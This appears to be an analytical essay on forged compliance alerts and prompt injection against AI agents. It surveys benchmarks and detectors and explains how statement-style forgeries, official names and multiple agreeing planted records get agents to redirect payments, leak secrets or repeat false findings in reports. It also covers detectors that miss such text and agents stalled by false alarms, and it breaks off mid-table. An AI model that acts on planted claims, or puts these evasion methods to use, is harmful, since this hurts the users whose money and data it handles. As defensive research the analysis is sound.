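In the United States, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times the figure for 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects these reports, says some of the costliest cases begin with a fake security alert, often from a bank. Reported losses to government impersonators alone were about $920 million, up from $789 million in 2024 (FTC, 2026). The totals include impostors who use other stories, so they do not measure safe-account fraud on its own, and they exclude losses that victims never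 reported.

In Britain, by contrast, losses to safe-account impersonation fraud fell 12% in 2025 and cases fell 11%, according to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, UK Finance attributes the fall to investment in fraud prevention and customer education. It represents the banks that made the investment, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the fall at least suggests that this type of fraud can be reduced.

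The treasury case also resembles what UK Finance calls an invoice or mandate scam, in which a criminal persuades someone paying a real invoice to send the money elsewhere. These scams cost victims £41.3 million across 2,305 cases in 2025. Businesses lost £28.0 million of that and got back £10.6 million. The criminal usually claims that the supplier has changed banks, which is the kind of harmless explanation that agents refused in the benchmark. The forged sanctions notice replaced that claim with the safe-account story and still led to a real debt being paid to the wrong account.

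Public advice focuses on the request to move money. The FTC promises never to tell anyone to transfer money. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI, 2026) also says it will never ask for a payment and that paying somebody will not unfreeze funds. It warns that professional branding does not make a message authentic, and it advises anyone in doubt to use the contact details on the government's website instead of those in the message. OFAC has issued a similar warning because scammers pose as its staff and demand fees to release money that they falsely describe as blocked.

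A person who follows such a rule can refuse to move the money and then ring the bank, without first working out whether their account is really in danger. The same rule would suit an agent, which could refuse any account number that arrives with a warning and then look into the warning. Fraud statistics show that people fall for this pattern, often with a persuasive caller on the line, but they are not evidence that a language model reading a web page falls for it for the same reasons.

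### Stalling an agent with false alarms

An agent that holds a payment whenever it reads an alarming notice will not send the money to a thief, but anyone who can show it a notice can stop it from working. At $500 each, 200 false alarms would cost the user as much as one stolen payment in the example above. The attacker earns nothing directly, but a competitor, an extortionist or someone who wants a company to miss a deadline might still find it worthwhile. The forgery is also simpler because it needs no replacement value.

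If enough alerts are false, holding every flagged payment also becomes the wrong policy. When a hold costs $500 and the penalty is $400,000, holding saves money only if more than one alert in 800 is genuine. If one in 2,000 is genuine, holding 2,000 payments costs $1 million and avoids a single $400,000 penalty. A user in that position would be tempted to tell the agent to ignore alerts, and would then risk the penalty when a genuine one arrived.

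Banks have the same difficulty with their screening software. The FFIEC advises that a high volume of false hits may mean a bank should review its screening programme, and OFAC allows an organisation that blocked property through mistaken identity to release it and file a report. Such errors can usually be reversed, but a wire transfer to a thief often cannot, so there is good reason to lean towards holding as long as each hold is short. If a reliable check took a few minutes and cost $20 instead of $500, holding would remain the cheaper policy unless fewer than one in 20,000 alerts were genuine.

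It is still unclear how easily forged alerts can stall an agent. Wei and colleagues mention that an earlier red-teaming study, *Agents of Chaos*, found denial-of-service weaknesses in OpenClaw agents, but they do not connect these with compliance alerts. The attack success rate cannot be used to detect stalling, because an agent that refused every payment would get a perfect score by making none of the benchmark's redirected payments.

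## Why statements pass defences that catch commands

A forged alert can do harm when the agent repeats its false claim in a document that other people rely on, even if the agent neither pays the wrong account nor stops work. Wei and colleagues saw this in their DevOps scenario, in which the agent helps an engineer keep a company's servers running.

The researchers compared three forged web pages that imitated compliance dashboards, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each page was designed to plant a false identifier of the kind engineers use to track their systems, and all three had the same delivery and official styling. Two were worded as commands (imperative phrasing) and the third as a statement (declarative phrasing).

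| What the page contained | What Sonnet 4.6 did | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An order to update the deployment history | Checked four sources and left the record alone | Safe |
| An order to put a new trace ID in the incident log | Called the page a prompt injection attack, but quoted the false ID in its warning | Partly compromised |
| A statement that an infrastructure fingerprint "does not match" the live storage system | Put the false value in a report to a vice president as an accepted "hard blocker" | Compromised |

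Sonnet refused to touch the deployment history even after finding that the deployment database listed the disputed record as valid. There was no mention of a problem in the chat logs or emails, and a status panel on the forged page contradicted the page's alert. In the fingerprint case, the researchers saw no defensive behaviour. They conclude that declarative phrasing bypasses every defence, however suspicious the content.

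### Whether phrasing made the difference

Results from three pages and one model are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Across the benchmark, 20% of web attacks succeeded against Sonnet. If phrasing had no effect and each page had a 20% chance of success, both commands would fail and the statement would succeed about 13% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

The pages also differed in more than phrasing. Sonnet had to change a record to obey either order, but only had to repeat the statement. It could also check the deployment history in a database on the machine, but the fingerprint claim concerned a mismatch with a live system, and Wei and colleagues do not say whether any local file could have contradicted it. A fairer test would use four pages about the same fingerprint. Two would order Sonnet either to report the mismatch or to change a record because of it. The other two would only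 state the mismatch, one where Sonnet would report it and one where it would change a record.

Other results from the same benchmark show that phrasing an attack as a statement is not enough to make it succeed. The twelve attacks that only displayed false values on dashboards also used statements, and they failed on every model. The forged sanctions notice failed on Sonnet too, although the researchers describe it as reporting a hold and offering an account without ordering anyone to use it.

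The requested action, as well as the phrasing, may explain these results. Redirecting money is a serious step that a treasury agent has reason to question, while repeating a finding in an incident report is routine. Across the benchmark, attacks that aimed to get protected data into Sonnet's output succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 30–35% for attacks on configuration files or payment destinations. These figures combine all three channels, so they are only suggestive.

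An agent can still do harm by repeating a false finding. A "hard blocker" is a reason to halt work until someone fixes the problem, and a vice president who reads about it sees a finding from the company's own agent, not a claim from a web page.

A careful engineer might also have mentioned the mismatch, but would have added that it came from a dashboard and that nothing else confirmed it. The benchmark's scoring does not clearly separate that kind of report from a credulous one. Sonnet's warning about the trace ID counted as a partial compromise only because it contained the false value, although no reader would have thought the value was genuine.

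### What training and filters respond to

Developers train models not to treat web pages as having authority to give orders. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave: by default, a model should treat instructions inside quoted text or tool results as information. Under this rule, the model learns from an order on a web page only that the page contains that order. A statement is already information, so the rule doesn't change how the model treats it.

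An order to edit a log also stands out because the user never asked for the edit. A discrepancy doesn't stand out in the same way, since an agent helping with an incident is supposed to collect and report discrepancies. Wei and colleagues argue that this makes the harmful action indistinguishable from the task.

Many systems add a detector, a separate program that screens text before it reaches the agent. In one method, known-answer detection, the detector instructs a language model to repeat a secret random word and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text presumably contained an order that the model followed instead. A false statement contains no order, so the model repeats the word and the text passes.

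Another detector, PromptArmor, uses a capable model to check whether the text contains a malicious instruction. "No" is arguably the correct answer for a forged alert that only makes claims.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested such detectors on 991 pieces of hostile text from attacks on web-browsing agents. Two people labelled each piece according to whether it contained an explicit instruction, and 390 did not. Two of the attacks came in both forms, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

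| Hostile text | Samples | PromptArmor | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions with instructions | 94 | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| Image captions without instructions | 204 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Web-page elements with instructions | 62 | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Web-page elements without instructions | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of samples each detector caught. Two other detectors, including the known-answer method, caught nothing in any category, so their failures are weak evidence about the effect of phrasing.

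The captions described product images that an attacker had altered, and the web-page elements were meant to trick an agent into entering a user's personal details. These samples show that the detectors miss hostile text that contains no instructions, but none was a compliance alert, so they do not measure how often the detectors would miss a forged sanctions notice.

Even among the 216 hostile pop-ups that contained an explicit instruction, no single detector caught more than two. Liu and colleagues think other text in the pop-ups obscured the instructions.

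They came closest to isolating the effect of phrasing when they rewrote 84 hostile comments by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the attacker's aim. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%, though their main results give 61% for the original comments, which would make the drop smaller. They do not report whether the rewritten comments still fooled an agent, which an attack would also need to do.

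Some detectors also miss instructions that are worded harmlessly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on an innocuously worded instruction inside a longer document, and they gave it scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The study attributes these scores to the instruction containing no harmful content for the detectors to recognise.

These detectors seem to respond to hostile wording more than to grammar, and a forged notice in the ordinary language of a finance department need not contain any hostile wording.

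Detectors and trained models may pick up such habits from their training examples. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the open models Llama 3 and Mistral trained to resist prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one defended version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The undefended model's refusal rates were 0.5% and 4%.

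Li and colleagues attribute this to training data in which attacks usually came late in the prompt, so the model learned to associate that position with attacks. Single words common in attacks, such as "override", also raised refusals of harmless text by up to 50%, while random technical terms did not. These experiments measured false alarms on older models, so they are indirect evidence about missed attacks. Still, a defence that relies on position and trigger words is unlikely to react to a calm statement that lacks both.

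### Falsified facts and on-topic instructions

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models produced industrial compliance documents such as chemical hazard summaries, customs classifications and inspection reports. Its 3,000 trials with injected text compared telling the model to set aside its instructions with telling it that a fact was wrong and needed changing.

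A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed the override commands but accepted the falsified facts in 45% of trials. The paper gives the model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. OpenAI's older GPT-4o obeyed the commands in 30% of trials and accepted the falsified facts in 100%. Most attacks of every kind succeeded against the three open-weight models.

The comparison suggests that models guard against takeover more than against misinformation. It is an imperfect test of declarative phrasing because the falsifying text still told the model to alter something. Half of the trials also put the injected text in the prompt itself, where it had more authority than it would on a web page. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction passes more easily because it resembles a normal request.

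Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, found a similar weakness in a newer model. They had a model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, so that each one concerned the user's own topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action or answer without adding a new action. For example, an attack could change the recipient of an email the user had asked for.

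None of the 40 original attacks worked on GPT-5.6-luna, but seven of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5%). With a sample this small, the true success rate for rewritten attacks could plausibly be from about 9% to 32%.

MELON, a defence that checks whether the agent would behave the same way without the user's task, let through eight of the rewritten attacks. A small trained detector and PromptArmor each let through three, but the agent finished 90% of users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. CaMeL, which restricts what untrusted text can change instead of trying to recognise attacks, let through one, and the agent finished 27.5% of tasks with it.

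The results show that an instruction is harder to resist when it resembles the model's current task, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three changes. The rewritten attacks were still instructions, so the results do not show how GPT-5.6-luna would handle a bare statement.

### What standard injection benchmarks measure

Recent models block nearly all the attacks in the usual tests. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents on 932 attacks from the AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ChatInject benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked every attack without any added defence. Three other models blocked at least 92.8% on each benchmark.

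The scaffold may explain part of that success, because Zhao and colleagues automatically denied every request for human approval, which could have stopped some actions the model attempted. But Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw, and a fifth of their web attacks succeeded, so the choice of attacks probably matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues say the scores were perfect because the three benchmarks mainly present malicious instructions as external content, which well-trained models often recognise.

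These benchmarks probably contain no purely declarative attacks. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 36 attack templates from AgentDojo and 105 from InjecAgent and found an instruction in all of them. That is partly true by definition, since their scheme assumes that every injection gives an instruction. For AgentDojo, however, Liu (2026) provides independent support in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, noting that all of the benchmark's attack goals are actions, so an attack cannot succeed merely by getting a false finding into a report. Neither source classifies ChatInject.

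Benchmark designers have a reason to leave out false statements. If a hostile page changes the facts, an agent that gives a different answer may be reasoning correctly from what it has read, so the designer cannot tell whether it obeyed the attacker or believed the page. The review procedure in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, explicitly separates commands from false statements by requiring a candidate attack to direct the assistant's behaviour without inventing or changing facts needed for the user's task. A forged alert without an order would fail both requirements.

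Real attackers do not always address commands to the assistant. The EchoLeak email presented its instructions as routine steps for the human recipient, which helped it get past a classifier that looked for orders to the assistant. In another disclosed attack, on Slack's AI assistant, Damianakis and Psounis found a directive phrased as a statement alongside a fake error message.

They also examined 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack a defended email assistant. Social engineering appeared in 67% of these, compared with 29% of templates from ordinary benchmarks. Only about 2% of distinct entries succeeded across this contest and a similar one, so the figures reflect what attackers tried more than what worked.

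OpenAI is more cautious about prompt injection than the benchmark scores would suggest. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the company has said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. It has also observed that effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which suggests that a perfect score against injected commands leaves much of the problem untested.

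### Filters strict enough to stop a statement

A forged alert can match a genuine one word for word. Even if it is trained on alarming statements as well as commands, a detector whose only input is the text cannot distinguish the two, so its detection rate on such alerts equals its false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 identically worded alerts are forged, a filter that blocks 90% of the alerts will stop, on average, 9 forgeries and 891 genuine warnings.

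A filter that catches commands could block genuine security advisories and let forged ones through. Genuine advisories often tell readers to install a fix or replace a key, while a forger can avoid commands and use statements alone.

A poorly matched filter can block much of an agent's legitimate work. Liu tested fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any result the agent needed. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69% of tasks and PIGuard 60%. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

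But detectors can avoid a high rate of false alarms. Liu found that a Horizon-Labs detector trained on text similar to what agents read blocked none of those tasks. It caught 82% of AgentDojo's injections with false alarms held to 1%.

That detector worked against injected commands, whose text differs from that of harmless tool results. The harmless results in the test were ordinary records, lists and confirmations, so the test does not show how often any of the detectors would block a genuine sanctions notice or security advisory.

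Even a low error rate adds up when a detector screens a page piece by piece. Liu and colleagues calculate that their combined text detectors would wrongly flag about 2.5% of harmless comments. Pages average 6.7 comments, so if the errors are independent, the detectors would wrongly flag 15.5% of harmless pages.

A narrower filter might do better against alerts that redirect money. It could flag any page that warns about an account and offers a replacement, whatever the phrasing, and few genuine alerts would match. None of these researchers tested such a filter, and it would have missed the fingerprint page, where the agent did harm by repeating a value rather than switching to a new one.

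## How much weight agents give official-looking sources

The forged sanctions notice carried OFAC's name, and a related forgery also carried the name of a large bank. Wei and colleagues do not report testing the same notice under an unknown name, so we can't tell from their results how much the name mattered. They did find that agents dismissed web pages that lacked institutional styling, such as advisory numbers and timestamps. But official styling was not always enough, since the notice worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not on Sonnet 4.6.

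### Forged authority on web pages

The best evidence that official names matter comes from *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They tested five open-source scaffolds for web-browsing agents, all running GPT-4o, on 500 tasks such as shopping and filling in surveys. Each page contained a lure that used one of five tactics to get the agent to grant a permission, download a file or disclose personal data. In the "trusted entity" tactic, the lure appeared to come from a government agency, a brand or someone the user knew. In the urgency tactic, the lure used time pressure or scarcity.

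| Scaffold | Trusted entity | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 85% | 58% |
| Browser Use | 81% | 83% |
| LiteWebAgent | 75% | 74% |
| Skyvern-AI | 70% | 43% |
| SeeAct | 68% | 55% |
| Average | 75.8% | 62.6% |

The percentages are attack success rates, and each scaffold's figure is based on 100 tasks. Forged identity did clearly better than urgency on three scaffolds and about equally well on the other two. The 85% is the highest of 25 combinations of scaffold and tactic, so luck probably raised it a little. Lures that presented the harmful step as part of the user's own task matched forged identity, succeeding 76.0% of the time on average.

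Wu and colleagues then removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-entity pages and changed nothing else. Success fell by 14.3% on average and by 30.8% on Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had logged compliance with government regulations as its reason for acting. Without the official wording, it instead logged that personal information should not be disclosed.

This is good evidence that official words have some effect on GPT-4o, but it is also evidence that most of the attacks did not need them. It is unclear from the paper whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but the average stayed above 60% either way.

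The agents also made little use of evidence that a lure was forged. In some tasks, the prompt included facts that contradicted the lure, such as the bank's real web address. When the harmful step seemed to fit the user's task, the lure succeeded 72.4% of the time with these facts and 75.2% without them. When the step conflicted with the user's goal, the rates fell to 53.4% and 55.4%. These figures, which cover all five tactics, suggest that the agents paid more attention to whether a step suited the task than to whether its source was genuine.

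### Authority among other forms of persuasion

Appeals to authority were less effective in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted text in copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. They tested six models, using seven principles of persuasion equally often. Authority accounted for 130 of the 948 successes, slightly less than a seventh.

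The authority attacks succeeded in 24% of their 540 runs, compared with 32% for attacks that claimed many other people had already complied and 18% for appeals to a shared identity. Results differed between models, and successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B most often used authority. Every attack also included a technique for manipulating language models, such as a planted chain of reasoning, so the benchmark never tested authority by itself.

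Korgul and colleagues got a larger effect by tying the attack to the user's task. They changed at most a fifth of the wording, for instance by referring to the details of an event instead of to "content". The attack's average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task, with each figure based on 210 runs. The starting rates are puzzling because the paper calls these the two most vulnerable tasks, yet both rates are far below the benchmark's 25% average. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample.

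A more tightly matched test found no effect of claimed authority. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one agent send requests to another, both running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each message with a clause claiming an official role had a matched version without it.

When the sender asked for an unsupported fact to be marked as verified, the recipient never did so, with or without the clause (0 of 60 in each case). When the sender pushed for an action the user had not approved, the recipient always requested it (60 of 60 in each case). The clause could not have raised the second rate, which was already 100%. The first rate could have risen but stayed at zero, although a true rate of up to about 5% could easily go unseen in 60 trials.

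A reminder of an earlier promise did change the recipient's behaviour. Both versions of the exchange included a limited agreement to help prepare a document. When the sender cited that agreement as a reason to go further, unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 to 58 of 60. The comparison message invited the recipient to judge the proposal on its merits, which may have made the recipient more careful and widened the gap.

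### Names that models already prefer

Language models favour some sources over others even when the content is equivalent, as Khan, Amani and colleagues found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026). They gave twelve models pairs of news stories, research papers or products that differed only in the source's name. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources.

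The effect of a source's name depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. An OFAC letterhead might similarly carry much more weight on a sanctions question than on a shipping address.

These preferences also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name but 53% of the time under its X handle, which the model apparently did not associate with the organisation. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these differences by impersonating brands. More simply, a forger could just use the organisation's usual name.

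In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found similar preferences in newer models working with real search results. In one experiment, they took two items that met the same requirements and swapped the sources shown with them, keeping the titles and descriptions fixed. All twelve models chose the same item more often when it had a preferred source's label, for products, hotels and research papers alike. For GPT-5.6-luna, the increase was 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

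A preferred source could also lead agents to pick the worse product. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent picked exactly one of the two. Agents picked the worse item a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a source the model tended to avoid. When the sources were reversed, they picked the worse item 2% of the time. These were ordinary search results without swapped labels, so other differences between the items may have contributed.

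Training can produce such a preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one shop's label appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. A model that mostly sees accurate notices under a regulator's name might similarly learn to treat the name as a sign of accuracy, but nobody has tested this.

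Models relied on the source partly to fill in missing information. When a listing did not give a price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. A payee file similarly lacks information about recent sanctions, and an agent that recognises OFAC's name may fill that gap by assuming that the notice is right.

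That last step is a conjecture, because the agents in both studies chose among competing items and none had to decide whether a warning was true.

### The Treasurer and the CFO

The emails in Wei and colleagues' benchmark seem to be evidence against the idea that agents comply because of a sender's authority. In the finance scenario, a forged email from the company's Treasurer asked for specific settlement details as part of a routine cross-check, and Sonnet 4.6 included the confidential values in its output. When a forged email from the chief financial officer (CFO), who outranks the Treasurer, asked more broadly for summaries of configuration files, Sonnet either asked for clarification or left out the sensitive fields.

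The researchers conclude that relevance to the sender's job outweighs rank. But the emails differed in precision as well as sender, so a precise request from the CFO might have worked too. The broad request was also easier to satisfy harmlessly, because an agent can summarise a configuration file without copying out its secrets. Leaving them out is therefore not clear evidence of distrust.

Instruction files in the agent's workspace provide a better comparison because both versions used the same channel. Agents ignored a file that asked for all relevant configuration details but followed one that listed which field to copy from which file. In the finance scenario, the precise version got all five planted secrets into the output. Wei and colleagues summarise this as "specificity beats authority". The result shows that specificity helps when the attacker wants particular values copied, but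 not that it makes a source more believable.

A CFO's authority comes from rank within the company, while OFAC's comes from its power to decide which payments are lawful. An agent could reasonably question a CFO who asks for processing codes and still take a sanctions notice seriously.

Wei and colleagues also observed that agents were suspicious of automated emails, such as those from no-reply addresses. Genuine compliance alerts are often automated, but this suspicion may not conflict with the success of the forged sanctions notice. The published comparison of senders used Sonnet 4.6, whereas the model that accepted the notice was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives no success rates by type of sender for either model.

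### Named colleagues and job titles

The benchmark's identity test used eight cases from the DevOps scenario. In each, the attack aimed to make Sonnet 4.6 reveal five planted secrets. All 40 secrets appeared in the agent's output when the workspace identified colleagues by name, compared with 19 when it used only job titles, such as "the incident commander".

Their explanation is that Sonnet normally matched an email's sender to a colleague it knew from the workspace, and could not once the names were gone. If so, the agent was responding to familiarity rather than official standing. Familiarity would help a forged notice from OFAC or a bank only if the workspace already mentioned that institution, as a treasury team's files might well do.

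The drop is large, but the 40 secrets came from only eight cases, and secrets within a case probably leaked or stayed hidden together. Every secret leaked in the version with names, so the change could only lower the rate. These eight cases were also easier for the attacker than the average attack of this type on Sonnet. The test is weak evidence about whether agents accept false claims, because the harm was the release of true but confidential information.

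### Formal and neutral wording

An official tone might persuade an agent even without an official name. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* by adding false passages to the search results of agents checking factual claims. Another model wrote the passages in three styles: scholarly, with citations and statistics; neutral, like a news agency's report; and informal, like a rumour.

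| Model | Neutral | Scholarly | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7% | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 42.4% | 36.9% |

The figures are the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one. Neutral wording misled all five models most often. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training makes models less likely to rely on overtly persuasive text, but they did not test that explanation.

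All five models date from 2024. The researchers later repeated part of their work on five newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half of the search results poisoned, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the original models. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of styles, so the advantage of neutral wording may not hold for current models.

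Even for the older models, the result is weak evidence against the idea that a regulator's name influences agents, because the scholarly passages imitated academic prose, which a sanctions notice doesn't use. A notice that reports a hold in flat administrative language is closer to the neutral style, so agents could give it more weight for its plain wording as well as for the regulator's name.

The same study may be relevant to how firmly an alert is worded. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims that contained hedges such as "results suggest", but 6.8% of the same claims when they were worded confidently. Those percentages correspond to only about ten errors against five. For false claims, confident wording made little difference, with error rates of 45.7% for the confident versions and 43.1% for the hedged ones.

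### Tool results and plain text

An agent receives a forged web page as the result of a tool call, which might make the page look more like a finding than the same words would in conversation. Bronder (2026) tested this in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* using Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than most of those above. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) or abstain. In the key trials, the only code it could see was false.

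| Where the false code appeared | Study | Model gave the false code |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 of 24 |
| Earlier assistant message | 1 | 0 of 22 |
| Earlier assistant message | 2 | 0 of 24 |
| Tool result | 1 | 14 of 24 |
| Tool result | 2 | 7 of 24 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 1 | 15 of 24 |
| Tool result, announced in advance | 3 | 57 of 60 |
| Plain text, announced in advance | 3 | 60 of 60 |

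The first two studies seem to show that a model gives more weight to a tool result than to its own earlier statement. The size of the effect was unstable, since the rate halved between two runs four days apart. The messages also differed in more than their source, because the user had told the model to retrieve the record before continuing and so had asked for the tool result but not for the earlier assistant message.

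The third study narrowed that difference but did not remove it. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both, although the instruction to retrieve a record still applied only to the tool result. One record then arrived as a tool result and the other as ordinary text in the same message, with the false code in one or the other. The false code worked every time it appeared in plain text. It therefore did not need to arrive through a tool, and the user's instruction to consult a record may matter more than the channel.

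Because almost every trial succeeded, the third study can't rule out a small advantage for either format. Bronder also points out that the colour-code task looks like a test, so the model may have just given the answer that seemed expected. The model had no evidence that the code was false, but it could have abstained, and the tool's description included a warning that the content it returned was not verified.

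The label "unchecked" did not help. The model gave the false code about as often as before, but when the record was true, its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The label was added along with nine other new fields and a different order, so any of these changes might have caused the fall. Adding a warning to a record does not guarantee that a model will direct its caution at the false records.

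Bronder had earlier given the model a tool that could look up the correct code. Opus 5 used it in all 144 conversations rather than relying on the message history, which contained a planted false code in 96 of them, and gave the right answer every time. This was a separate run with different instructions, so it does not measure how much the tool improved the results. The tool was also free to use and always right.

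In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, too, the forged pages appeared in material the user had asked for, at the stage where the agent was to process emails, review notes or cross-reference sources. An agent may therefore give weight to a sanctions notice found there because the user requested the material, as well as because the notice carries OFAC's name. It would be useful to know whether an agent would give the same page as much weight if it came across it by accident.

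### Telling authority, relevance and specificity apart

Relevance has the cleanest test of the three. Wu and colleagues placed a harmful extra step at the end of an online registration form and changed only the sentence that introduced it. No official body appeared in any version. When the sentence described the step as part of registering for the course the user wanted, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time. When it named a different course, the rate was 48.4%, slightly below the 55.0% for a form with no such sentence. The success rates for each scaffold are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about 60 trials per version in total.

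Relevance is therefore at least as well supported as authority, but the results don't show which has the larger effect. The test that removed official words used different pages and tasks, so its 14.3% drop can't be compared with the 30-point gap between the two courses.

For a sanctions notice, the source's prestige is also hard to separate in principle from its relevance to the question. OFAC is an authority on whether a payment is lawful, which is the question an agent faces when it is about to pay. The medical journal's name worked for health papers but not for computer vision papers, and the Treasurer was a natural person to ask about a settlement. In each case, the name may have helped because it suited the question, and a more prestigious but less relevant name might have done worse.

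Specificity is the least understood factor. A notice that does not identify the payee or the account gives the agent nothing to act on, however much the agent trusts the source. The attack therefore requires some detail to work, and only the effect of additional detail could show whether precision makes a notice more persuasive. Wei and colleagues' comparisons do not separate these two roles of detail.

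The missing experiment would simply attribute the same sanctions notice, about the same payee, to OFAC in one version and to an obscure monitoring company in the other. The results from GPT-4o suggest that the second version would succeed less often but still sometimes work. The test would need a model that accepts the original notice, which Sonnet 4.6 did not.

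## Why many alerts arouse suspicion and many agreeing records persuade

A forged alert that works on one dashboard can fail when every dashboard shows one. Wei and colleagues report that the agent then became suspicious of the coordinated pattern and rejected all the alerts. In their email attacks, by contrast, agents rejected a false routing number (the code that identifies a payee's bank) when it came from one source but accepted it when five records agreed on it.

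Alerts on five dashboards probably arouse suspicion because they describe five separate problems, and a single forger explains so many rare events at once better than coincidence does. A routing number that appears in five records is probably persuasive because all five describe the same fact, and records of a true fact usually match. But a forger who can write to all five records can make them match too.

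This explanation fits both findings, but no experiment shows that any agent reasons this way. Wei and colleagues mention the rejected alerts while describing how they developed their attacks, and they don't say how many trials or dashboards they used. Adding alerts also changed other things. When every dashboard raised an alert, the agent had no clean page left to compare, and one of the extra alerts may have been implausible in itself.

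In an earlier design, several forged dashboards contained the same embedded script. An agent objected that three of them had served identical code, but it also objected that the script would overwrite a file the CFO had approved, so the repetition may not have been decisive.

### How agents checked a false routing number

Wei and colleagues describe five generations of email attack, of which only the last worked:

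1. The email asked outright for credentials. Agents flagged it whoever the sender was.
2. The wording was neutral, but the false values contained suspicious words. The agent noticed them and refused.
3. The false value looked realistic, and the email came from the team's treasurer. The agent compared the value with five configuration sources, which agreed with each other and not with the email.
4. The email referred the agent to a planted file containing the false value. The agent found that the file disagreed with all the others.
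5. The false value appeared in five places, including meeting notes, an audit trail and a list of payees. The agent accepted it.

In the third case, the agent identified the email as a likely business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The agent's method, which the researchers call "consensus verification", also worked against the dashboards with false account numbers. It failed in the fifth case because it tests whether records agree but does not check who wrote them.

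Agreement among the records may not fully explain the fifth result. The planted notes also made the new number look like a routine change that colleagues had discussed weeks earlier, whereas the email in the third case announced a last-minute change. Wei and colleagues suggest this history is why the agent did not suspect fraud. They did not test five records without the history or one record with it. They also don't say whether any file still showed the old number.

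The researchers describe the five sources as independent, but they planted all five themselves. This attack also needs more access than their threat model gives the attacker, who can plant content in only one channel. The result therefore shows what agents do after someone has corrupted several of the user's records, which is harder than sending an email.

### Five alerts and one forger

A worked example shows why five alerts can be less believable than one. The numbers are illustrative. An agent checks five dashboards, one of which covers the payee. On any one check:

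- A genuine severe alert appears on a given dashboard with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the other dashboards.
- Someone forges alerts with probability 1 in 10,000. Half of these forgeries affect only the payee's dashboard, and half affect all five.

The odds that an alert is genuine are the probability of seeing the observed pattern for genuine reasons divided by the probability of seeing it because of a forgery. If the alert appears only on the payee's dashboard, that is about 1/1,000 divided by 1/20,000, or 20 to 1 in favour of genuine.

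If five alerts each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, the chance that all five appear is one in a quadrillion. The chance of a forgery that affects all five dashboards is still 1 in 20,000.

| What the agent sees | Probability if genuine | Probability if forged | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert on the payee's dashboard only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 to 1 genuine |
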